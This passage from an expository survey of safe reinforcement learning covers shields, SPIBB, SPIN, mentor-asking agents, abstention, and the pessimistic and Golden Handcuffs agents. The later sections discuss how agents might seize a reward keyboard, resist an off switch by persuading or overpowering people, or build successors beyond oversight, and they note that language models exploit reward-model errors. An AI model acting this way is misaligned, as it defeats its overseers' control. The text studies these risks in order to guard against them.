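The value in step 3 is the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first meeting danger, if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on.

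These intervals need a lot of data. A problem with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states per action has 800 transitions, so at δ = 0.1 the margin after N visits is about 2.2/√N. At θ = 0.2, an action whose possible outcomes are all perfectly safe except for one trap needs more than 121 visits to pass if it never led to the trap in the data, and more than 484 if it did so in 10% of recorded attempts.

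The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that passes. When none does, the program keeps the action with the highest value and any others whose values are within a small distance κ of it. With a small dataset, many states may have no passing action, and in those states the shield only ranks the actions without certifying that any of them is safe.

The certificate also applies to each action separately and does not account for risks already taken. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of ending in a trap and otherwise returns the agent to safe ground. Its value is 0.9 if the probabilities are known exactly, so it passes at θ = 0.2 every time. An agent that takes ten such shortcuts in a row has a 65% chance of ending in a trap.

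### Combining the shield with SPIBB

The shield first changes the default policy by setting the probability of every removed action to zero and dividing their original probability equally among the remaining actions. SPIBB then treats the removed actions as unknown, so it copies their new probability of zero and optimises over the rest as usual.

In the example state used for SPIBB, the default takes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only A and B are known. If the shield removes D, the other three gain 0.033 each. SPIBB copies C's new probability of 0.233 and gives the remaining 0.767 to B. The agent now takes C more often than the original default did, even though C has only three visits.

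Any guaranteed improvement is therefore relative to the shielded default, which may do worse than the original. SPIBB's proof also requires that the default policy collected the data, which the shielded default did not. Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy uses only actions that pass the shield, but they do not fix this gap in the improvement proof.

They tested the combination 1,000 times on each of four problems, and estimated the default from the data each time.

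| Problem | States | Tolerated risk θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems with five traps | 50 | 0.2 | Average slightly below zero on the smallest datasets, but better than without the shield |
| River with waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | Average above zero; better worst runs in general |
| Frozen Lake, a grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | Almost no policies with a negative score |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 118,000 | 0.01 | Worst 1% of runs better than the unshielded average at every dataset size |

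Galesloot and colleagues judged safety from these scores. Only dangerous states carry a negative reward, so a negative average proves that the policy sometimes reaches one. A policy with a positive average may still reach dangerous states, because rewards for reaching the goal can outweigh the occasional penalty.

On small Frozen Lake datasets, the shielded agents avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The shield requires only that the goal remain reachable after each action, so an agent can satisfy it by wandering indefinitely. The shielded default also got worse on some problems as data accumulated. More data narrowed the intervals, which let more actions pass at the same θ, including some that the shield had correctly blocked.

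The two methods conflict when data are thin. If a count is low, SPIBB follows the default, while the shield assumes the worst case and may remove an action that the default uses safely. Which is right depends on the default. In three of the four problems, the default acted at random half the time, so the shield had many mistakes to remove. These experiments don't show how much the shield would reduce the performance of a careful default.

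Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they recomputed a shield while an agent was learning online. Their shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions with too little data, and it sometimes kept the agent away from large parts of the environment. On a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early on. Because the agent visited that route so often, it looked safer than the alternatives, and the shield then kept the agent on it. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of runs, above the tolerated risk of 5%.

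The shield did much better on a task with a strong pull towards a gravity well, where the final policy was unsafe in 3.9% of runs, compared with 99.2% without a shield. On another task the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding risky one, each 100 steps long. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of runs ended badly, compared with none when the shield looked 100 steps ahead.

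### A default that used to be safe

A default can also become unsuitable after the data have been collected. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) studied this by simulating a patient with type 1 diabetes whose sensitivity to insulin changes over time, and a recommender system whose user has seasonal interests. In both cases, the default was near-optimal at the start.

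The SPIN method tests whether a new policy will be at least as good as the default in a future episode. It reweights the recorded returns to estimate how each policy would have performed in every past episode, fits a trend to these estimates, and forecasts both policies' performance with margins of error. It replaces the default only if the lower bound of the new policy's forecast is above the upper bound of the default's.

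The table shows how often each method made the recommender worse than its default. The target was at most 5%.

| Speed of change | SPIN | Safety test that assumes no change | No safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 4.7% | 19.8% | 37.6% |
| Medium | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes past returns vary more, which widens the margins of error. The test then rejects more new policies and keeps the default. Slow change leaves the margins narrow even as the old data become less accurate. Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones.

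SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's own actions don't cause the change. Its guarantee doesn't cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot. It also still judges a new policy only by comparison with the default. If a patient's body changes so that the original insulin dose becomes dangerous, SPIN keeps prescribing that dose until it can confidently forecast that another policy will be better.

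## How can an agent ask for help while it is still learning?

An agent that learns online can collect the data it lacks by trying an action or by asking a mentor, a human or machine supervisor who can answer questions or take control while the agent runs. For example, a program that adjusts insulin doses could call a doctor instead of waiting for its records to reveal a change in the patient. Each request takes up the mentor's time, but trying an action without asking can lead to a permanent error, such as a fatal car crash, that later good performance can't make up for.

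*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty of learning without help with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state that gives 0 forever. An agent on its own can't tell them apart in advance, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess loses almost all the reward it could have earned. It can avoid this by asking one question of a mentor who knows which action leads to the reward.

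Much of learning theory makes assumptions that avoid this problem. Some results assume that the agent is reset at intervals or, like those for R-max, mainly concern environments where every state is reachable from every other. Others compare the agent with a good policy only on the states that the agent reaches. An agent in Hell gets a perfect score by that standard, because all actions there are equally good. Plaut and colleagues start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each follow its own path, and define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. They want both the regret and the number of requests over T steps to grow more slowly than T, so that the agent comes to perform almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

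### How small risks compound

They begin with safety alone, using a model from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Let μₜ(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s causes no catastrophe at step t, if none has happened before. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

μ₁(s₁, a₁) × μ₂(s₂, a₂) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T)

Suppose the agent is safe with probability 0.999 at each step, while the mentor's choices in the same states would be safe with probability 0.99999. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor's choices would have a 99% chance. The difference per step is only about 0.001, which would be negligible in most learning problems.

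The measure of failure is therefore the total difference between the logarithms of the two products, about 0.99 in this example. Plaut and colleagues require this total to approach zero as T grows. A running total of losses cannot shrink during a deployment, but a user who plans a longer deployment must be able to set stricter rules from the start and end up with a smaller total. A second version adds up the differences in probability instead of multiplying, which measures the total irreversible damage.

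The agent never observes these probabilities. In practice, people see only whether a catastrophe happened, and by then it is too late to use that information. The agent's only feedback is the mentor's answers.

### Asking unless a similar case is on record

The agent has a learned predictor that guesses what the mentor would do. It also keeps a list of unfamiliar states in which it asked for help, with the mentor's action in each. At every step it does the following:

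1. Predict the mentor's action in the current state.
2. Among the listed states where the mentor took that same action, find the nearest.
3. If it is more than a distance ε away, or there is none, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and add the case to the list.
4. Otherwise, take the predicted action.

The agent also asks on a small random fraction of steps to train its predictor.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a car's predictor outputs "accelerate". The nearest listed state is 0.05 away, but the mentor braked there. The nearest state where the mentor accelerated is 0.4 away, which is more than ε, so the car asks for help. Like a visit count, the test applies to a state-action pair, so an action can be unfamiliar even in a familiar state.

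The test works only if knowledge carries over between similar states, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. Let π_m(s) be the mentor's action in state s. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

|μₜ(s, π_m(s)) − μₜ(s, π_m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

In words, if the agent is in s and copies what the mentor did in s′, the risk differs from that of the mentor's own choice in s by at most L times the distance between the two states. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should carry about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the agent would need a different measure of distance, one that put the two spots far apart. Without local generalization, no algorithm can guarantee safety, even if the theorem's other main conditions hold.

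### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to an easier problem into a solution to a harder one. (The 2024 paper covered only the avoidance of catastrophe, and only for one specific algorithm.) The easiest problem is to predict the mentor's action when the mentor reveals it after every step. Suppose an algorithm makes at most five mistakes on this problem. If it instead sees and learns from the mentor's action on only a random tenth of the steps, its expected number of mistakes is at most ten times as high, or 50.

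The distance test then limits the harm from each mistake. A wrong prediction passes the test only if the mentor took that action in a state within ε of the current one, so by local generalization it adds at most Lε to the risk. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, 50 mistakes add at most 0.05 in total.

The drawback is that the agent makes more requests. When it asks about an unfamiliar state and the mentor confirms its prediction, the new case is more than ε away from every earlier one with the same action, and a bounded space has room for only a limited number of such cases. If states lie on a line of length 1 and there are two actions, the limit is about 2,000. In a run of 10,000 steps, the agent would then make at most about 3,000 requests, including 1,000 random ones to train its predictor. If states lie in a unit square, the limit is more than a million, so it no longer rules out asking at every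 step.

The safety guarantee extends to reward without any change to the algorithm. The agent never observes rewards or catastrophes, so it behaves the same however "catastrophe" is defined, and the guarantee holds for every definition that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues choose definitions based on the probabilities of moving to particular states, and show that the agent's path stays close to the mentor's. A single departure can lose all the remaining reward, so the regret is at most T + 1 times the added risk. In the example, an added risk of 0.05 over 10,000 steps limits regret to about 500, out of a possible reward of 10,000.

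### How often the agent has to ask

If states have n coordinates, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and prove that, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d · log T + 1/σ)

requests ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + average of Dⁿ)

Here D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, and d measures the complexity of the set of policies that the mentor might be following. The number σ, between 0 and 1, describes how widely the environment spreads its next states. At σ = 1 they follow a fixed distribution, and smaller values let the environment concentrate on states that are awkward for the agent. (A version for σ = 0 uses a stricter measure of complexity.)

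Both exponents are below 1, so the average regret and the rate of requests approach zero. The table shows how slowly this happens, using only the power of T.

| Coordinates | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

A camera image has thousands of coordinates, so an agent that works from images could ask for help at nearly every step of any realistic run and still stay within the theorem's limit. That limit also keeps growing with T, whereas KWIK learning has a fixed limit on "don't know" answers, however long the run.

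Earlier regret guarantees for agents with mentors assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues believe theirs may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient where states never repeat, errors can be permanent and nobody resets the environment. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and the agent must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's. The agent learns only from its requests for help, and they suggest that an initial dataset could greatly reduce how many it needs. The mentor may be imperfect, but regret is measured against the mentor, so the agent is not guaranteed to avoid the mentor's errors.

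### Abstaining when there is no mentor

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round it sees an input and either commits (follows that policy) or abstains, which always earns 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is, and committing at the origin has a positive reward. The reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

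For a run of T rounds, the agent draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin, divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), and follows this rule:

1. If the input lies outside the cubes that cover the ball, abstain.
2. If it lies in a cube where past rewards show, with a margin of error, that committing does harm, abstain.
3. Otherwise, commit and record the reward.

Like R-max, the agent is optimistic inside the ball and commits in any cube until the data rule that out, but it is completely pessimistic outside the ball. The radius limits the loss from this optimism. For a million rounds the radius is 13.8, so with L = 1 the worst mistake loses about 14, which the agent can recover in 14 perfect rounds.

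Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. If inputs come from a distribution with an infinite average distance from the origin, for some reward function, any algorithm that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. This includes standard methods that begin by trying every action.

They also prove that caution cannot help if every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose all inputs in a run of T rounds lie at distance T, and committing either always earns 1 or earns 1 − L·T at that distance. The agent can find out which only by committing. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once loses 999 in the bad case, while never committing misses out on 1,000 in the good case. Whatever the agent does, its expected regret in at least one of the two cases is proportional to T, so it cannot learn safely.

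When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most, up to constant factors,

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where v measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the cost of abstaining outside the ball. The first grows more slowly than T for any n, but the number of cubes rises exponentially with n. For a million rounds, about 2,800 intervals cover the ball in one dimension, while in two dimensions it takes about 600,000 squares, which leaves fewer than two rounds per square.

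An agent that always abstains never loses more than 1 per round, so the bound is useful only when it is below 1. If we set L + v to 1 and ignore the last term, the bound in one dimension is 1.9 per round after a million rounds and 0.43 after a billion. In two dimensions, it falls below 1 only after about 10²⁰ rounds.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* tests abstention outside this theory, in an experiment where 12 language models used software tools to carry out 144 tasks. Adding instructions to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the model could quit raised safety by 0.17. No comparison prompt urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused these gains.

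### Which signals tell an agent when to ask?

Both theorems assume that the agent can measure unfamiliarity exactly. Real agents have to rely on imperfect signals, which several experiments have compared in CoinRun, a video game where the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used the average and spread of five networks' value estimates to decide when an agent should call for help. With ten training levels, including the spread improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead, but one step gives a mentor little time to react.

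*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) provides a harder test. It trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand wall. The training data fit both "get the coin" and "go right", so an agent ought to ask for help here.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) gave such an agent a mentor, a second network trained on the levels with moved coins. Each time the agent asked for help, the mentor supplied one action. To decide when the agent should ask, they tried five signals based on its action probabilities, such as a low probability for its most likely action. They also tried Deep SVDD, a network that learns to place familiar observations near a central point and flags any that land far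 from it. They ran each method on 1,000 levels at many thresholds and compared scores at equal rates of asking.

All the methods did better than never asking, and the five simple signals did about equally well. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat all five and matched the better version of Deep SVDD. With the simple signals, the agent rarely asked when the coin came into view and mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests worked better because more of them came early.

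To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained controllers directly on the test levels to choose between the agent and the mentor. These beat every other method and even the mentor alone. A controller given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and it seemed to react to ledges instead. They infer that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. If so, no signal computed from its internal features or action probabilities can react to a misplaced coin.

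Plaut describes a 2026 follow-up in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The best methods were again simple ones. One asks when the agent's most probable action has a low probability, and the other asks with a fixed probability at each step. Deep SVDD and ensemble disagreement did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand control to the mentor.

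Asking for help with a fixed probability per step works here because the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. At 1% per step, it has a 39% chance of asking by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. Levels where it finds the coin end early, so most requests come after it has gone a long time without succeeding. Plaut points out that this is safe only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent could ask too late.

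Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments: three grid worlds, eleven video games and five robot tasks. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, scores an agent by its reward minus a penalty for each step the mentor controls, averaged over a range of penalties. Because the agent has no contact with the mentor in training, they chose its threshold for asking by letting a weakened copy of the agent ask the full agent for help on the training tasks. This worked almost as well as choosing with the real mentor in most environments, although they had excluded environments where they could not build a suitable weakened copy.

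None of the 23 methods was best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random was again hard to beat. Signals based on the agent's outputs did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. However, Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its default settings, so tuning might narrow the gap.

All these signals fell well short of controllers trained with access to the test tasks and the mentor. On the robot task with the smallest gap, packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best practical method scored 0.73 and the worst of these controllers scored 0.83. Simple signals came close to the trained controllers in only three environments, including a grid with deadly lava where the agent's confidence separated safe moves from dangerous ones unusually well. In 15 of the 19 environments, including CoinRun, the controllers did better when they saw the raw observations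 than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities.

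## Can deferral protect against events unlike anything in the data?

An agent that counts visits needs a list of states, and one that asks for help based on distance needs a measure of similarity. Someone has to choose these before the agent starts, and either may fail to register an event that nobody thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a cautious rule that may be enough in a simple environment: take only actions that the mentor has already taken in the current state. The rule permits almost no actions if states rarely recur, and it may permit actions that are no longer safe if the environment changes.

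Treating the agent's whole history as its state settles what the state should include, but it makes counting visits useless because the agent passes through any history at most once. Measuring the distance between histories is not much better, because two histories can be nearly identical by most measures and still differ in which actions are safe. For example, the logs of two chemical plants may agree on 9,999 of 10,000 entries and differ only in whether someone closed a particular valve on the first day, yet opening a tank could be safe in one plant and deadly in the other.

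### A prior over every computable environment

An agent can compare explanations of its entire history instead of comparing states. Each explanation is a computer program that reads the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards, possibly using everything that has happened so far. Before seeing any data, the agent gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth and a 20-bit program about a millionth. After each step, the agent multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights. The agent's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This is Solomonoff induction, and an agent that maximises its expected reward under such a prior is called AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent earns more than AIXI on average over all computable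 environments weighted this way, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment.

The preference for short programs is an assumption, but a learner needs some such assumption. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the example of an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, with f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these data, and equal numbers of them give each possible value of f(0). A learner with no preference among them can predict nothing, whereas one that prefers short programs will favour f(x) = x. However, which programs are short depends on the programming language, and no computer can carry out the full calculation, because no general method can determine which programs will ever finish.

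This prior is useful for safety because it includes, for every event that has not happened yet, a program in which that event leads to disaster, and nobody has to list those events in advance. For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one behaves identically until someone opens the tank, after which it gives terrible rewards. While the tank stays closed, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weights. If the extra instruction takes 10 bits, the longer program still has 1/1,024 of the shorter one's weight after a million uneventful steps.

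### Planning for the worst likely model

Cohen and Hutter's agent uses these disaster programs by planning for the worst case. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and at each step the agent does the following:

1. Rank the programs by weight and take them from the top until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total.
2. Find the policy whose value is highest when judged by whichever of these programs is worst for it.
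3. Draw a program and a guess about the mentor's policy at random, according to their weights, and calculate what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the value from step 2 by more than a random positive amount, or if that value is zero, let the mentor act.
4. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 2.

Suppose four programs have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the last predicts disaster if the agent opens the tank. At β = 0.95 the agent considers the first three and may open it. At β = 0.97 it considers all four, so the worst-case value of opening the tank becomes zero.

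Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent is never the first to cause a given event, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the starting weight of the true environment and c is the relative weight of its variant in which all rewards are zero after the event. If c and w are both a thousandth, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would raise w and relax this requirement. The theorem covers only events that are cheap enough to compute for a program in the agent's set to watch for them.

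In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of asking approaches zero, but the proof doesn't establish how long this takes. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. However close β is to 1, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

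Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose an operator types in the rewards. The data fit both a program in which the reward is whatever number someone types and one in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both programs seriously would leave the keyboard alone, because it would expect seizing it to bring little reward if the second program is right.

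### An agent with something to lose

In 2026 Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen designed a related agent, Golden Handcuffs, that maximises average reward over all the programs instead of planning for the worst case. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows any reward down to −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore expects a new scheme to offer at most a small gain, with some chance of an enormous loss.

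A mentor takes over whenever the best value the agent can achieve, by its own estimate, is −1 or lower. "Value" here means a discounted average reward per step, so it lies between −L and 1. If p is the probability of receiving −L at every step from now on, the value is at most

1 · (1 − p) − L · p = 1 − (L + 1) · p

With L = 999, this reaches −1 at p = 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of a permanent reward of −L is enough to make the agent defer to a mentor, even if it expects perfect rewards otherwise. If it expects 0.5 per step otherwise, 0.15% is enough. No real situation is worth less than 0, so the trigger responds only to possibilities in the prior that the data have not ruled out.

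Such an agent would learn little about what its mentors can do, so it also hands over control at random. At step t it starts a handover with probability t^(−1/3), picks one of its mentors, and lets that mentor act for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. At γ = 0.95 this works out as follows:

| Step | Chance of starting a handover | Length of handover | Share of time under mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 46 steps | About a third |
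| 1 billion | 0.1% | 69 steps | About 7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 92 steps | About 1% |

### Measuring novelty by where a program would stop

The agent has no separate novelty detector, but its designers can partly characterise when the trigger fires by using stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history one symbol at a time and halts exactly at that moment. The program can't look ahead, and nothing marks where the history ends.

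In the chemical plant, the moment someone first opens the tank has low stopping complexity, because "stop the first time anyone opens the tank" is a short program, however long and noisy the earlier readings are. An unremarkable moment, such as step 48,271,906, usually has no such description, so the program has to contain the step number, which takes about 26 bits or more. Low stopping complexity therefore means that something easy to describe has just happened, usually for the first time. The measure doesn't require a list of states or a distance between them. However, step 1,048,576 also counts as novel, even if nothing happens then, because it is 2²⁰ and so has a short description.

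Moments like these are limited in number. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (2017) proves, for a closely related version of the measure, that at most 2ⁿ moments in any one history have a complexity of n bits or less. Even an endless history therefore contains at most 1,024 moments with a complexity of 10 bits or less.

The safety proof connects this measure to the trigger by constructing the disaster programs. It takes any program that fits the data and attaches a second program that reads the history. When the second program halts, the reward permanently becomes −L. If the second program has k bits and attaching it takes c more, the agent must give permanent −L a probability of at least 2^(−(k+c)). For k + c = 12, that minimum is 1/4,096, so the trigger is certain to fire if L is at least 8,191.

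The same calculation applies before the agent acts. The value of the agent's situation equals the value of its best action. If the trigger has not fired, that value is above −1, so the best action can't complete such an event.

### No simple event for the first time

The safety theorem follows from this. Let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that recognises an event E from the agent's history and latest action. There is a constant C such that if

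L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the optimising policy, which acts whenever no mentor does, never causes E before a mentor has caused it. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's theorem, this holds with certainty, with no failure probability. If E describes a catastrophe and the mentors would never cause it, it will not happen through the agent's actions.

The required L is enormous, though. L = 999 covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text. At 50 bits, L must be about 10¹⁵, and at 1,000 bits, about 10³⁰¹. Both K(E) and C depend on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a description can be much shorter for a reader who already has the relevant information. For example, "Text of *Hamlet*" is enough for someone who owns a copy. If programs in the prior could use existing knowledge this way, a complicated danger might need only a short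 description, but Golden Handcuffs does not analyse such a version.

The theorem also applies to recurring events: the optimising policy can cause the nth occurrence only if n · log²(n + 1) is greater than L / 2^(K(E) + C). If that ratio is 100, the mentors must have caused the event nine times before the agent may cause it. This condition works much like SPIBB's count threshold, but it applies to every event that a short program can recognise, including those nobody has listed.

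### Nearly as good as the best mentor

The other main theorem limits how often the agent does worse than a mentor, excluding mentors it almost never picks. For any ε > 0, in the first T steps, the expected number at which some mentor would do better than the agent by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so these steps become a vanishing share of the total. The 2/3 comes from a tradeoff in how often the agent hands over control. Handing over at random with probability t^(−1/3) takes up about T^(2/3) steps, ignoring logarithms. The errors that remain because the agent has seen too little of its mentors also contribute about T^(2/3). More frequent handovers would reduce these errors but take up more steps.

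This guarantee is slow to take effect. The theorem limits the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps, and one term of the limit is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). A shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the sum cannot exceed T anyway, and the limit is uninformative until it falls below T. With L = 999, that takes more than 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

The performance theorem for Golden Handcuffs also compares the agent with mentors who start from wherever the agent now is, a weaker standard that even an agent trapped in "Hell" can meet. The theorem therefore gives no protection against traps. Only the safety theorem can provide that, and only for traps whose entrance a short program can recognise.

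### Why a larger L means more false alarms

Every time the trigger fires in the true environment, it is a false alarm in one sense, because the reward of −L never comes. The designers prove that the expected number of these deferrals, over an endless run, is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is again the starting weight of the true environment. If the true environment is a 100-bit program, ln(1/w) is about 69. With γ = 0.95 and L = 999, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. The agent defers for safety only finitely often on average, so these deferrals become a negligible part of a long enough run.

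The limit exists because each mistaken warning lowers the weight of the programs that predicted −L. When the agent gives −L some probability and an ordinary reward arrives instead, the true program's share of the weight rises. That share starts at w and can't exceed 1, so the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward at the next step can add up to at most ln(1/w) over the whole run. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agent also predicts rewards further ahead, and those predictions take longer to test.

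The trigger needs a predicted probability of roughly 1/L or more, so each deferral uses up at least about that much of the total. Doubling L halves the probability needed to trigger a deferral and so doubles the limit on the number of deferrals. At L = 10¹⁵, enough for an event with K(E) + C just under 50 bits, the limit is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ steps, or 44 billion years at one step per second. The actual number could be much lower, but the proof doesn't rule out an agent that leaves nearly everything to its mentors for any practical length of time.

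### From an ideal agent to a program

The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable, because it averages over all programs. Its designers note that Cohen and Hutter's approach could restrict the prior to events that a program can check quickly, but the resulting agent would still be very slow. They suggest approximating the prior with neural networks instead. As of December 2026, nobody has published an experiment with the agent, and the only later analysis is also theoretical.

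That analysis, in Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), examines whether an agent with an approximate world model would defer at the same moments as one with the ideal model. Suppose the probabilities that the two models give to any event differ by at most b, whatever policy the agent follows. Their value estimates can then differ by up to (L + 1) · b, so the decisions are certain to agree only if the ideal value is further than that from the threshold. Planning errors widen the gap. With L = 999, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the probabilities can shift the value estimate by 1.

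A designer could ensure the agent never misses a deferral by raising the threshold by (L + 1) · b. But at b = 0.002, this moves the threshold from −1 to 1, the highest possible value, so the agent defers at every step. The large L that protects against rare disasters also makes the agent extremely sensitive to errors in its model.

These errors are hardest to control in unusual situations. Suwandi gives an example in which the learned model is exactly right except after one rare observation, when it gives a 50% chance to something that is certain. If that observation occurs in one run in a million, the average error is tiny, but the model is badly wrong in the situation where a mentor might be needed. If training reaches a history with probability p, the guaranteed limit on the model's error there is proportional to 1/√p, so the guarantee weakens as histories become rarer, and there is no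 guarantee for histories that training never reaches.

Even if both agents defer at the same moments, their actions in between can differ. In another of Suwandi's examples, two actions look equally good on average over two possible environments. The ideal agent picks one, and an arbitrarily small error leads the approximate agent to pick the other. Neither defers, but in one environment the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails. Suwandi notes that this does not contradict the original theorems, which concern the ideal agent. An approximate version would therefore need its own proof that its actions between deferrals are safe.

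### Good surprises, inherited trouble and successors

The designers also note that even with unlimited computing power, the agent couldn't tell good novelty from bad. Suppose no mentor can find a cure for some disease, but a short program could recognise the first cure. An L large enough to block a catastrophe of the same complexity would then also block the cure. Cohen and Hutter's agent can choose heads more often than its mentor does, but it too avoids being the first to cause any event that the theorem covers. More capable or adventurous mentors would let the agent do more, provided someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

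The mentors must also act safely in situations they did not create. A careful surgeon might never begin a certain operation but could still do harm by taking over someone else's halfway through. Control can pass repeatedly between the optimising policy and several mentors, so each inherits the results of what the others have done. A mentor's good record when working alone is therefore weak evidence about how it would act after taking over.

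The optimising policy plans as though no mentor will ever take over, so it plans no steps to prevent a takeover. This resembles proposals for an agent that plans as if nobody will press its off switch. Such an agent may still learn that people will dismantle it after pressing the switch, and then try to persuade them not to or gain power over them. Golden Handcuffs predicts that its agent will be more robust because its trigger for deferring is internal, but does not prove this.

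The override also may not extend to other agents. The optimising policy might build a successor that isn't subject to it, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem would rule this out only if the mentors never build such a successor themselves and a short enough program could recognise, from the agent's own history, the action that completes one. If the successor were assembled gradually, from steps that each look routine, there might be no such program short enough for any practical L.

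## How far may a new policy depart from the default at a stated risk?

The Golden Handcuffs agent exists only in theory, but developers already use a simpler device to hold language models near a default policy. A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and whose action is the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to earn a high score from it. The reward model makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a language model trained on its score alone may exploit them. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, often the model as it stood before this stage:

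maximise: average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each response y to a prompt x:

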